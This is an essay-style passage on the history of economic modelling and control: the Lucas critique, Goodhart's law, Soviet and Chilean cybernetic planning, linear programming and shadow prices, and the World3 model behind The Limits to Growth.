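Here *p* is the general price level and *p*ᵉ is the level people expected (both in logarithms), and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a better price for their own product. The variance of prices between markets is τ², and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, θ is a half. If a government then tries to raise output with surprise bursts of inflation, and σ² rises to three times τ², θ falls to a quarter and a surprise of the same size raises output by half as much as before. Steady inflation doesn't raise output, because *p*ᵉ rises along with *p*.

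An economist with data from a period of steady policy would find a reliable relation between inflation and output in this imaginary economy. More data from the same period would strengthen the economist's mistaken belief that the relation would hold if policy changed.

Lucas called the models' success at forecasting unquestioned. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, which let them follow gradual changes in behaviour. But he argued that good forecasts under one policy are no evidence about what another policy would do. He also thought economists could predict how people would respond to a policy if the government followed a fixed rule that everyone understood.

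### Goodhart's law

High inflation and Friedman's arguments persuaded many central banks to stop managing booms and slumps and concentrate on inflation (Milbourne, 1990, *Money and Finance*). They tried to curb inflation by controlling the quantity of money, which would work only if the amount of money people held depended predictably on their incomes and on interest rates.

The economist Charles Goodhart had helped estimate that relation at the Bank of England in 1970 and found it quite stable. A later Bank study, quoted in Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, judged such equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls what followed. The Bank cited his result as one argument for lifting its limits on lending in 1971, since the result implied that interest rates alone should be enough to control the money supply.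 Commercial banks responded by offering much higher interest rates to compete for deposits. Some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back into a bank. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation implied, and the equation failed within about two years. The equation for narrow money, mostly cash and current accounts, kept working through 1973.

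Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to follow. In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Britain did not announce a target for broad money until July 1976, so the British case involved a measure that the Bank of England relied on but that was not yet a formal target.

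Luck may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on his own law, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to pick the measure with the steadiest past relation to incomes. Some of that steadiness would have been luck, so the chosen measure should deteriorate more than the others even if nobody uses it for control. But luck alone would not make it the least reliable.

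Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap but differ in basis and scope. Lucas deduced his critique from assumptions about how people make decisions. It applies to any policy change that alters their expectations, even if the government isn't using the statistical relation in question to set policy. Goodhart generalised from a few observations about relations used for control. His law also covers officials, who may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation so that they can report success. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is broader than Goodhart's wording and drops his qualifier "will tend to". AI researchers have widened the term further to cover training that over-optimises a proxy, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suspect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*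 that its meaning has become ambiguous.

Goodhart later helped show that the collapse is sometimes avoidable. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a lender who scores applicants on data that the applicants can fake at a cost. Suppose each unit of some item adds *b* points to the score, and faking *a* units costs *ca*²/2. An applicant then fakes *b*/*c* units and gains *b*²/*c* points. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 4, everyone gains one point, so the lender can subtract one point from every score and predict as well as before. The applicants still waste effort on faking, because anyone who stopped would lose a point. The correction works because the lender knows the cost of faking and it is the same for everyone.

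### How often the equations break

The Lucas critique shows that a relation can break when policy changes, but not how large the break will be. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, published by Australia's central bank, points out that changing behaviour is costly. People may therefore barely respond to a small policy change.

Several economists looked for the instability Lucas had predicted and found little. In 1984 Olivier Blanchard examined the sharp tightening of American monetary policy that began in 1979, which should have been an ideal test. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates had shifted, but the Phillips curve, which by then included expected inflation, had hardly moved. Neil Ericsson and John Irons surveyed the literature in 1995 and found almost no convincing demonstration that the critique had mattered in practice. These findings count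 against treating every fitted relation as useless for policy, though they do not refute Lucas's logic. Economists have to test how much a particular relation changes when policy does.

Other economists tried to build models that would still hold when policy changed. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* took a modest approach, keeping an existing model but letting the expectations in it adjust to each policy. A more ambitious approach was to derive the whole model from things that policy supposedly doesn't change, such as people's patience and firms' technology.

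Both approaches face a logical difficulty. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own method is open to his critique. Lucas compared policy rules as if each would last forever, but people who have seen governments change the rules will expect more changes and act accordingly.

By 2008 many central banks used the ambitious models, but most versions had no banks that could fail, and they did not predict the deep recession that followed the financial crisis. Other forecasting methods missed it too, so the failure was not specific to Lucas's approach. But a relation that holds when monetary policy changes can still fail for reasons the model leaves out.

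### The curve since 2022

In 2022 Jonathon Hazell and three colleagues estimated the curve by comparing American states, where long-run inflation expectations are similar because the states share a central bank. They found that unemployment had only a small effect on inflation, even in the early 1980s. They argued that inflation fell sharply in those years mostly because people came to expect lower inflation.

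The inflation that followed the pandemic was hard to explain with any simple version of the curve. Annual consumer price inflation in America fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% in June 2023, yet unemployment was 3.6% in both months. In 2023 Ben Bernanke and Blanchard attributed most of the initial surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages, which then faded. They thought the tight labour market had a smaller but more persistent effect. The same year, Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued that the curve becomes steep when vacancies outnumber job seekers, so inflation can fall a long way while unemployment hardly rises. Phillips's original curve was also steepest where labour was scarce.

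These explanations are partly compatible, and one episode is too little evidence to determine how much each contributed. Central banks still use the curve to think about inflation, but their versions include expected inflation, which Phillips left out.

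## Cybernetic planning in the Soviet Union and Chile

Phillips's rules for steering an economy belong to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. By the early 1970s, engineers in the Soviet Union and Chile hoped to use it to run state-owned industries.

### Feedback, and Wiener's doubts

A system has feedback when the result of its action affects what it does next. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Phillips wanted to prevent repeated overshooting, which engineers call hunting.

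In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener reports the same thing in cats. He and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth put a load on a cat's thigh muscle until a tap made it contract rhythmically. They treated the muscle and its nerves as a circuit that overcorrects, and used engineers' methods for such circuits to calculate a rate of 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30, but most were between 12 and 17.

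The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to apply these methods to society. He declined, partly because social conditions change too soon to produce long runs of comparable statistics. Figures for steel production before and after the Bessemer process, for example, describe two different industries, so combining them gives a longer series but no more information. He also thought social scientists disturb what they study. "An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market", he wrote. He concluded that social research could never be accurate to more than a very few decimal places, and that his friends' hopes for it were false. He had no more faith in the free market, where he saw coalitions, betrayals and slumps instead of self-regulation.

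Wiener was perhaps too pessimistic about short runs of data, since the effect of distance on trade has stayed roughly the same for more than a century. His worry that studying a society disturbs it was better founded. Soviet planners depended on figures from factory managers, who knew the planners would use them to set the factories' targets.

### How many responses a controller needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved a limit on what any controller can do. Suppose the weather warms a room by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 9, and a cooler has three settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 3 or 6 degrees. If the cooler uses the first setting for a rise of 1 to 3 degrees, the second for 4 to 6 and the third for 7 to 9, the room always ends up 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm. This reduces nine possible disturbances to three possible outcomes, and no other policy or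 choice of three settings could leave fewer.

Ashby, an English psychiatrist, called the general result the law of requisite variety. It assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a particular outcome for only one disturbance, so three responses can produce it for at most three. Nine disturbances therefore leave at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law is

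*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

This is a minimum, and a controller may do worse. In Ashby's example of nine disturbances and three responses, even the best choice of responses leaves five different outcomes. The controller must also know which disturbance has occurred before it responds.

The minimum number of outcomes is lower if the system absorbs some disturbances by itself, as thick walls absorb changes in the weather. If each response gives the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the minimum falls by a factor of *k*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment using only two responses, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

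Ashby wrote that his law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a theorem about how one can fill in a table, so no invention can break it, but a government also can't use it to find out how many disturbances its country faces or how many different outcomes people will tolerate. Ashby nevertheless used it to argue that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He admitted that this claim needed testing and said its chief virtue was exactness. The precision was clearly false, because he had counted neither the disturbances nor the responses, and a single frightening order can prevent many different acts at once.

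Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls requisite variety "a limited tautology". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences". Both descriptions are fair. (Ashby and Roger Conant's later good regulator theorem is a separate result.) Under the law of requisite variety, a planning office that can issue only a few kinds of instruction must keep stocks to absorb shocks, tolerate uneven results, or let people in the factories respond for themselves.

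### Kantorovich's shadow prices

The Soviet planners' best mathematical tool predated cybernetics. In the late 1930s a plywood trust asked the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide work among its machines. His answer became linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited and every relation is proportional, so that twice the output takes twice the inputs.

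Imagine a workshop that makes coats and shirts. Its planners value a coat as much as three shirts.

| | Cloth | Labour | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coat | 3 metres | 4 hours | 3 |
| One shirt | 2 metres | 1 hour | 1 |
| Available | 120 metres | 110 hours | |

If *c* is the number of coats and *s* the number of shirts, the problem is to make 3*c* + *s* as large as possible while 3*c* + 2*s* is at most 120 and 4*c* + *s* is at most 110. The best plan is 20 coats and 30 shirts, which uses all the cloth and labour and is worth 90.

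Now suppose the workshop gets five more hours of labour. The best plan becomes 22 coats and 27 shirts, worth 93, so each extra hour adds 0.6. Each extra metre of cloth adds 0.2. These are the shadow prices of labour and cloth. They let a manager judge a new product without recalculating the whole plan. A jacket that needs 2 metres and 3 hours uses resources worth 2.2 shirts, so it is worth making only if the planners value it at more than that.

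Shadow prices hold only within a range. Once the workshop has 160 hours, it puts all its cloth into coats, and further labour is worth nothing. Shadow prices also depend on the values planners assign to goods. If a coat counted for five shirts, the best plan would include no shirts. As Shalizi explains in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), Kantorovich avoided this problem by assuming that the planners had already fixed the proportions of goods they wanted, but planners must still choose those proportions instead of values.

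In Soviet doctrine, value came from labour, so Kantorovich included a proof that his prices were proportional to the labour each good required. Shalizi notes that the same proof would work for any other input, such as water or electricity, and suspects that Kantorovich knew this and included the proof as ideological cover.

### A computer network for the Soviet economy

Soviet journalists and philosophers denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s, mostly without having read Wiener. Gerovitch (2015) writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* that military scientists quietly went on building computers and helped rehabilitate the subject after Stalin's death. In its 1961 programme, the Communist Party called cybernetics crucial to building communism. The next year, an adviser to President Kennedy warned that closed-loop computer control might give the Soviet Union "a radically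 new production technology" by 1970.

By 1960 about three million officials were tracking the Soviet economy, according to *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017), which draws on Benjamin Peters's history of the project. One forecast implied that within 20 years planning would need as many officials as the country had workers. Like Scott's extrapolation of energy use, the forecast extended a trend to a point it could not reach, but the paperwork was a serious problem and the planners badly needed help with it.

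Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kiev, proposed the All-State Automated System, or OGAS, to link some 20,000 computers at major production sites to hundreds of regional centres and a hub in Moscow. It would take 30 years, cost 20 billion roubles and employ about 300,000 operators. Glushkov also suggested replacing cash with electronic receipts, which would have given Moscow the kind of complete record the Technocrats had expected from energy certificates.

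The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. Glushkov had expected support from Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier, but both were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, won approval for a counterproposal to install computers at important sites without connecting them. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* reports that the 1971 party congress endorsed only local information systems.

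### Computers, false reports and rival ministries

Historians and critics offer three main explanations for the failure of computerised planning: too little computing power, false data from enterprises and rivalry between ministries. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them concerns different parts of the history.

The Soviet Union was short of computing power. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a count of 5,500 computers there in January 1970, against 62,500 in the United States. Glushkov's network would have needed nearly four times the Soviet total. *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), which draws on declassified archives, reports that in 1968 Soviet computer production was 1/22 of the American level and computing power was 1/65. But this shortage does not explain the Politburo's decision well. Scarce computers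 are a reason to share them over a network, and the Politburo approved more computers while refusing to link them.

False reporting would have undermined OGAS even with excellent computers. Suppose the manager of the clothing workshop has 110 hours of labour but reports only 90 to get an easier target. The computer then recommends 12 coats and 42 shirts, worth 78 instead of 90. This plan is optimal for the reported hours, so a faster computer would only produce the same plan sooner. Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for such lies. Even honest data took work, and *Optimizing things in the USSR* cites a researcher who spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

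Figures could mislead planners even when nobody had falsified them. In 1971 the Soviet computer industry reported output worth 114.4% of the plan. Bodrova and colleagues found that it had made only 5 of the 20 planned machines of one new model, the R-20, and had not submitted another, the R-30, for official acceptance. Most of the excess came from extra small computers and from parts that factories in the same ministry delivered to one another. Total value was a poor proxy for the computers that the planners needed. The following year, six R-20s stood idle because they had arrived without software.

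Rivalry between ministries best explains why nobody built the network. Gerovitch describes the ministries as fiefdoms that did not want to share information or power. Each built its own information system, incompatible with the others. Gerovitch relates in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that even before Glushkov, Colonel Anatoly Kitov had proposed that military computer centres process economic data in peacetime, but the military disliked sharing its facilities. Reynolds reports Peters's paradox that the first civilian computer networks came from "cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists".

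Rivalry explains why OGAS lost in 1970, but that doesn't show it would have worked. A finance minister could have doubted a 30-year, 20-billion-rouble project without selfish motives. Glushkov expected the first fifteen years of investment to return fivefold, but nobody had run a similar project on which to base that estimate.

The systems the ministries did build are a discouraging precedent. Gerovitch writes that about 4 billion documents a year circulated through the economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. Lower officials still distorted their reports to make things look better. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

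### Could a modern computer do it?

Shalizi made the best-known case that even honest planners could not compute an optimal plan. With the fastest methods he knew of, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough to solve a linear programme grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to decide. A problem a thousand times larger could therefore take about 30 billion times as long.

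The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is of no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan must specify where each product goes. With a thousand locations, the plan must cover 12 billion combinations of product and location, and the calculation takes about a thousand years. Settling for a slightly worse plan saves little time, and no known method finds the right shadow prices faster than it would take to compute the plan itself.

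The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell had answered an earlier version of this objection in 1993. They pointed out that each product uses only a tiny fraction of the others as direct inputs. A planner can therefore start with a list of final goods, work out the inputs they need, then the inputs to those inputs, and continue until the additions are negligible. If each of 12 million products has 100 direct inputs and 20 rounds are enough, this takes 24 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. With a thousand locations, it takes 24 trillion, which is still modest for a supercomputer.

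Shalizi had considered whether the problem might be easier if parts of the economy could be planned independently, but he rightly objected that almost every industry competes for the same labour. Cockshott and Cottrell need only the much weaker assumption that most pairs of products have no *direct* connection. A bakery and a shipyard both employ people, but neither uses the other's output as an input.

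However, Cockshott and Cottrell's fast method solves an easier problem than Kantorovich's. It calculates the inputs needed to produce a given list of goods when each good has only one recipe. It doesn't show which recipe to use when there are several, or what to give up when resources run short. Cockshott has proposed ways to improve a plan step by step, but they do not guarantee the best one. Fixed inputs make the best plan harder to find. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a whole plane and crew however few passengers it carries. When inputs are not proportional to output in this way, there is no general method for finding the best plan quickly.

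Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is also out of date as a theoretical limit. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that linear programmes can be solved in roughly *n*^2.4 steps, which by the same scaling would cut Shalizi's example to about six months. Neither figure is a forecast, since the new method is not practical software. But mathematicians keep lowering the exponent, so a claim that planning is impossible should not depend on it.

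The objections that don't depend on computing speed have held up better. Shalizi argues that planners would still have to value millions of goods against one another, and that citizens disagree about those values. People also change their minds once they see what a plan delivers, so planners need feedback from what sells and what does not. *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), by the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, goes further, arguing that much of the relevant knowledge arises only when people trade, so no planner could collect it beforehand, even if everyone reported honestly.

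### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende, elected president of Chile in 1970, wanted to bring about socialism by constitutional means, and his government was rapidly taking over companies that it had to learn to manage. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer to propose using Beer's cybernetics on a national scale (Medina, 2012, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*). Beer arrived that November and designed a four-part system called Project Cybersyn.

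| Part | Purpose | What it achieved by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carry messages between factories and Santiago | Worked and was in regular use |
| Cyberstride | Detect problems in factory data | Ran on data from some factories |
| CHECO | Simulate the national economy | Ran as an experiment and did not guide policy |
| Operations room | Display information for decisions | Existed as a prototype, never in regular use |

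For Cyberstride, the most technically interesting part of the project, engineers drew a flow chart of each factory and chose a few quantities to report daily. For each quantity, Beer compared actual output with what the factory could do at present (its capability) and what it could do if managers removed the obstacles (its potential). If a factory produced 60 units a day, with a capability of 80 and a potential of 100, its productivity was 60/80 = 0.75 and its overall performance was 60/100 = 0.6. Such ratios allowed officials to compare a cement works with a textile mill.

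The software then had to decide whether a change in a ratio mattered. A simple filter updates its estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (new reading − old estimate)

where *K* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the readings are noisier. If the old estimate is 0.80, the new reading is 0.60 and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 0.75. Cyberstride used a more elaborate method that the British statisticians Jeff Harrison and Colin Stevens had recently developed. It calculated the probabilities that a surprising reading was a passing blip, a lasting jump or the start of a new trend.

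A warning went first to the factory's managers, and to higher officials only if the managers failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. This was a sensible use of Ashby's law, because the people in a factory have many more ways to respond to a broken machine than a minister does. In this respect Beer's design was less centralised than critics often assume, although the government still chose the goals and owned the factories.

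Cybersyn remained far from complete. According to Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), by May 1973 it included, to some degree, about a quarter of the nationalised companies, which earned about half of that sector's revenue. Mueller's *Control* quotes Medina's conclusion that real-time data for most of the economy "remained a pipe dream". The operations room, with its seven futuristic chairs, looked like the bridge of a spaceship, but designers had to draw many of its displays by hand. Photographs of the room have probably made Cybersyn seem more finished than it was.

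Beer also proposed Cyberfolk, which would have given citizens a dial at home to show how happy they were with government policies. Mueller, a political economist, objects that nobody had worked out how a turn of the dial would lead to a law or bind an official.

### The strike of October 1972

The telex network had its one serious test in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against Allende's government and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Flores used the network to coordinate the response. Factories reported shortages and available trucks, and officials in Santiago redirected supplies. Medina describes about 2,000 messages a day. Beer later wrote that a senior minister had told him the government would have fallen without these cybernetic tools.

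Fast messages almost certainly helped, but the credit belongs to the telex machines and the people who ran them. The strike did not test Cyberstride's forecasts or the economic simulator. The minister's judgement also reached the public through Beer, who had designed the system. Government supporters kept factories open and volunteered to move goods, and the strike ended in November, soon after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. Without a comparable strike in which the government lacked the network, nobody can say how much difference it made.

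Another truckers' strike began in July 1973, when the network was still available, and continued until the military overthrew Allende on 11 September. This makes the first strike weak evidence that cybernetics could keep a government in power, but it does not show that the network was useless, since no message system could have stopped the coup. The new regime abandoned the project, which "was never completely implemented", according to Medina's 2011 book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*.

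### What people still use

Linear programming is the clearest lasting contribution of these attempts. Airlines use it to assign crews, and refineries use it to choose blends of crude oil. Shalizi points out that it can also include a limit on pollution, whose shadow price is the value of the extra output that one more unit of pollution would allow. Markets in pollution permits are based on the same idea. The method works well for a refinery because its managers know their equipment and have a fairly clear objective, profit, while planners for a whole country lack both that knowledge and a clear objective.

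Filtering has lasted too. Wiener worked on it during the Second World War to predict the paths of aircraft, and in 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a version that updates its estimate with each new measurement. The Apollo spacecraft used Kalman's version to navigate to the Moon. A spacecraft's motion follows known equations, and nobody alters its position reports to get an easier target. Forecasters still use the family of methods behind Cyberstride. These methods can detect a fall in a factory's output early, even without a theory of the national economy.

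Interest in Beer has revived since 2023, the fiftieth anniversary of the coup. Evgeny Morozov's podcast series *The Santiago Boys* (2023) told the story of Cybersyn, and an exhibition in Santiago that year reconstructed the operations room. Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) applies Beer's ideas to companies and public bodies whose rules leave nobody responsible for a bad decision. For example, an airline employee who can only repeat a policy cannot help a passenger whose case the policy does not cover. Requisite variety is more promising here than in national planning, because an investigator can list the cases the employee faces and the responses the rules allow.

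## World models and The Limits to Growth

Chile's engineers wrote CHECO, the economic simulator in Project Cybersyn, in a programming language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The language was made for system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester began developing at MIT in the 1950s to help companies understand why their production kept swinging up and down. By 1971 he was using it to simulate the world until 2100. The next year a team of MIT researchers published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a larger version of his model to argue that continued growth would probably end in collapse.

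### Stocks, flows and delays

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, such as people, factories or ore, and the flows that fill or drain them, such as births, investment or mining. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* likens it to a set of vats with pipes and valves. A feedback loop forms when the level of a stock affects its own flows. A positive loop reinforces change. For example, $100 in a bank at 7% interest earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second. A negative loop counteracts change, as when a growing population runs short of food and more people die.

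Delays can make a negative feedback loop act too late. *The Limits to Growth* includes a calculation for the insecticide DDT, which passes slowly from fields to the sea and into fish. If the world had begun phasing out DDT in 1970 and stopped using it by 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995.

A small example shows how a delay can lead to collapse. A reservoir holds 500 units of water, and rain adds 100 a year. A town uses 100 units a year, which it could do forever, but then its use starts to grow. If the town responded as soon as the water level fell, it would cut its use back to 100 in year 2 and keep nearly all its reserve. Suppose instead that measuring the problem, arguing about it and replacing the pipes delay the cut until year 6.

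| Year | Use, growing 25% a year | Water left | Use, growing 5% a year | Water left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 125 | 475 | 105 | 495 |
| 2 | 156 | 419 | 110 | 485 |
| 3 | 195 | 323 | 116 | 469 |
| 4 | 244 | 179 | 122 | 447 |
| 5 | 279 (305 wanted) | 0 | 128 | 420 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 420 |

The fast-growing town loses 64% of its water supply in one year and has no reserve left. The slow-growing town has the same delay but needs a cut of only 22% and keeps most of its reserve. This is overshoot, in which growth carries a system past the level it can sustain before the response takes effect. Doubling the reservoir would postpone the fast-growing town's shortage only from year 5 to year 7, although here that would be long enough for the cut to take effect.

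Before he modelled the world, Forrester modelled a city in *Urban Dynamics* (1969). He concluded that subsidised housing makes a struggling city worse, because it attracts more poor people than the city has jobs for and takes up land that employers could use. He advised cities to demolish some of their slum housing and make room for businesses. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he extended the argument to government programmes in general, which he thought were often useless or harmful. But his urban model did not track what happened to people outside the city, so a policy could look successful because it moved poor people elsewhere.

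### From World2 to World3

Forrester published his first world model, World2, in *World Dynamics* (1971). *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) treats it as the beginning of global modelling. The Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists, then commissioned a more detailed study. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used a model called World3 for the study and wrote it up as *The Limits to Growth*.

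World3 links population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution in about 150 equations. It has only one population, one kind of long-lived pollutant and one resource that stands for all metals and fuels. It leaves out countries, trade and politics.

The team's baseline, called the standard run, assumed that people would keep behaving as they had since 1900, and that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the run, population and industry grow until the easily mined resources are gone. Industry must then spend more of its capital on obtaining resources, which leaves less for new factories, until investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out. Farms and hospitals depend on industry and decline with it. Population keeps rising for a while, because children already born grow up and have children of their own, and then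 falls as food and health care run short.

The team then tried to prevent the collapse by adding technologies from 1975 onwards.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
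| The same, and twice the yield from all land | Pollution |
| The same, and perfect birth control | Erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

All of these runs end in collapse before 2100. Holding population constant after 1975 did not prevent collapse by itself, because industry in that run kept growing until it used up the resources. The model became stable when the team stopped both population and industrial growth and made some other changes. They stopped the growth by limiting families to two children and investment to replacing worn-out capital.

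### What the book predicted

The team wrote that its graphs were "not exact predictions" of any quantity in any year, and left off the vertical scales for this reason. It compared using the model to throwing a ball into the air, when you know that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but not exactly where it will land. The team also thought the model was valid only until growth stopped, since people would surely change their behaviour during a collapse and nobody knew how they would change it.

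The team was much bolder about the general shape of the future. It wrote that, without major change in the present system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within ...". That is a law-like claim about a system with only one example, and "certainly" was too strong. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that the team built an exploratory model but presented it as predictive, and that critics attacked it as a predictive model.

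One common criticism is simply wrong. Critics often say that the book predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. These dates come from a table of known reserves, which has nothing to do with the runs of World3. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, they will last

ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years

Some of the results, in years from about 1970, were as follows.

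| Resource | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The critics added the figures in the third column to 1972 to get the years when resources would run out. But known reserves are only what companies have found and can extract profitably, and the team wrote immediately afterwards that availability would depend on prices, new mining methods and substitutes. When the team included these factors in a separate model of chromium, the metal lasted 125 years instead of 95, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more years.

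The team's wording encouraged the misunderstanding. It gave each resource a "probable lifetime" if use kept growing at the current rate, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years". The table was meant to show that steady growth in use can exhaust even a large stock quickly. For example, multiplying chromium reserves by five makes them last only 1.6 times as long, and that arithmetic is correct whatever the size of the reserves.

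### Nordhaus and the data

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a paper subtitled "Measurement without Data". He complained that its 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships did not come from empirical studies. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the models, describes the dispute in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

Nordhaus tested the population equations by plotting birth rates against national income for several countries. Beside the data he drew a curve, which he attributed to Forrester, showing how birth rates would respond to rising consumption if food, crowding and pollution stayed constant. The curve looked nothing like the data.

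Forrester and his colleagues replied in 1974 that the comparison was unfair, because food and the other influences had not stayed constant in the real countries. When they ran the full model, its birth rates fell with income roughly as the real ones did. They were right about the comparison, but this match was not strong evidence for the model. Errors in several equations can cancel out when the equations run together, and errors that cancel out for past data may not do so in the future. Estimating the effect of each influence separately would have been better.

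World3 had more data behind it, including a graph of birth rates against income, but the quality varied. The team had almost no global figures on how pollution affects life expectancy, so it tried several curves and chose one it considered cautious, since the choice made little difference to the model's overall behaviour. Donella Meadows later wrote, in a passage that EncycloReader reproduces, that some of the model's numbers were "pure guesses". Dennis Meadows defended the numbers by saying that the model matched the trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976). But the team knew those trends when it built the model, and all of them were trends of growth, so they contained no information about what a collapse would look like.

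Some of the variables were also hard to connect to anything measurable. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) reviewed the sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, which proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person and compared this to South Korea's level. Nordhaus pointed out that South Korea's national income per person was $7,190. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus could find no such variable in the model. He calculated that even the corrected figure was about a tenth of the average income in rich countries, although the book had promised the comforts of those countries. Richardson's arms race equations had a similar problem, since he changed his mind about what *x* stood for.

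### One improvement or many

In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom*, a critique of *The Limits to Growth*. They reran the world models with small yearly improvements in finding resources, controlling pollution and growing food, and found that these could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, made the related objection that the *Limits* team had let some things grow exponentially and not others.

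The technologies in World3 mostly arrived all at once. Recycling, for example, cut resource use per unit of output to a quarter in 1975 and never improved after that. The formula for reserves shows the difference that steady progress makes, for example to a 250-year supply when output grows by 3% a year.

| Resource use per unit of output | How long the supply lasts |
|---|---|
| Constant | 71 years |
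| Falls to a quarter at once, then stays constant | 114 years |
| Falls by 2% every year | 125 years |
| Falls by 4% every year | Forever |

In the last case, total use falls by 1% a year, so even over infinite time it adds up to only 100 years of use at the current rate. The outcome depends on whether efficiency improves faster than output grows, a possibility the team's one-off improvements could not represent.

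But a steady 4% is a demanding assumption, because after a century each unit of output would need less than 2% of the material it needs today. *The Limits to Growth* also gave evidence that such progress becomes harder. At one sugar plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it.

So far the evidence is mixed. The world uses less material per unit of output than it did in 1972, and the team adjusted the model for this in 1992. But total use of materials has kept growing, because efficiency has improved more slowly than output has grown. The Sussex group showed that collapse was not inevitable in the model, but not that progress in the real world would continue fast enough to avoid it.

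### Three changes of ten per cent

The team argued that the exact numbers in World3 mattered much less than how its parts were connected, and that better numbers might change the date of a collapse but not whether one happened. Vermeulen and de Jongh tested this in 1976 and found that changing three of the model's parameters by 10% each in 1975 averts the collapse of population, a result quoted in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019).

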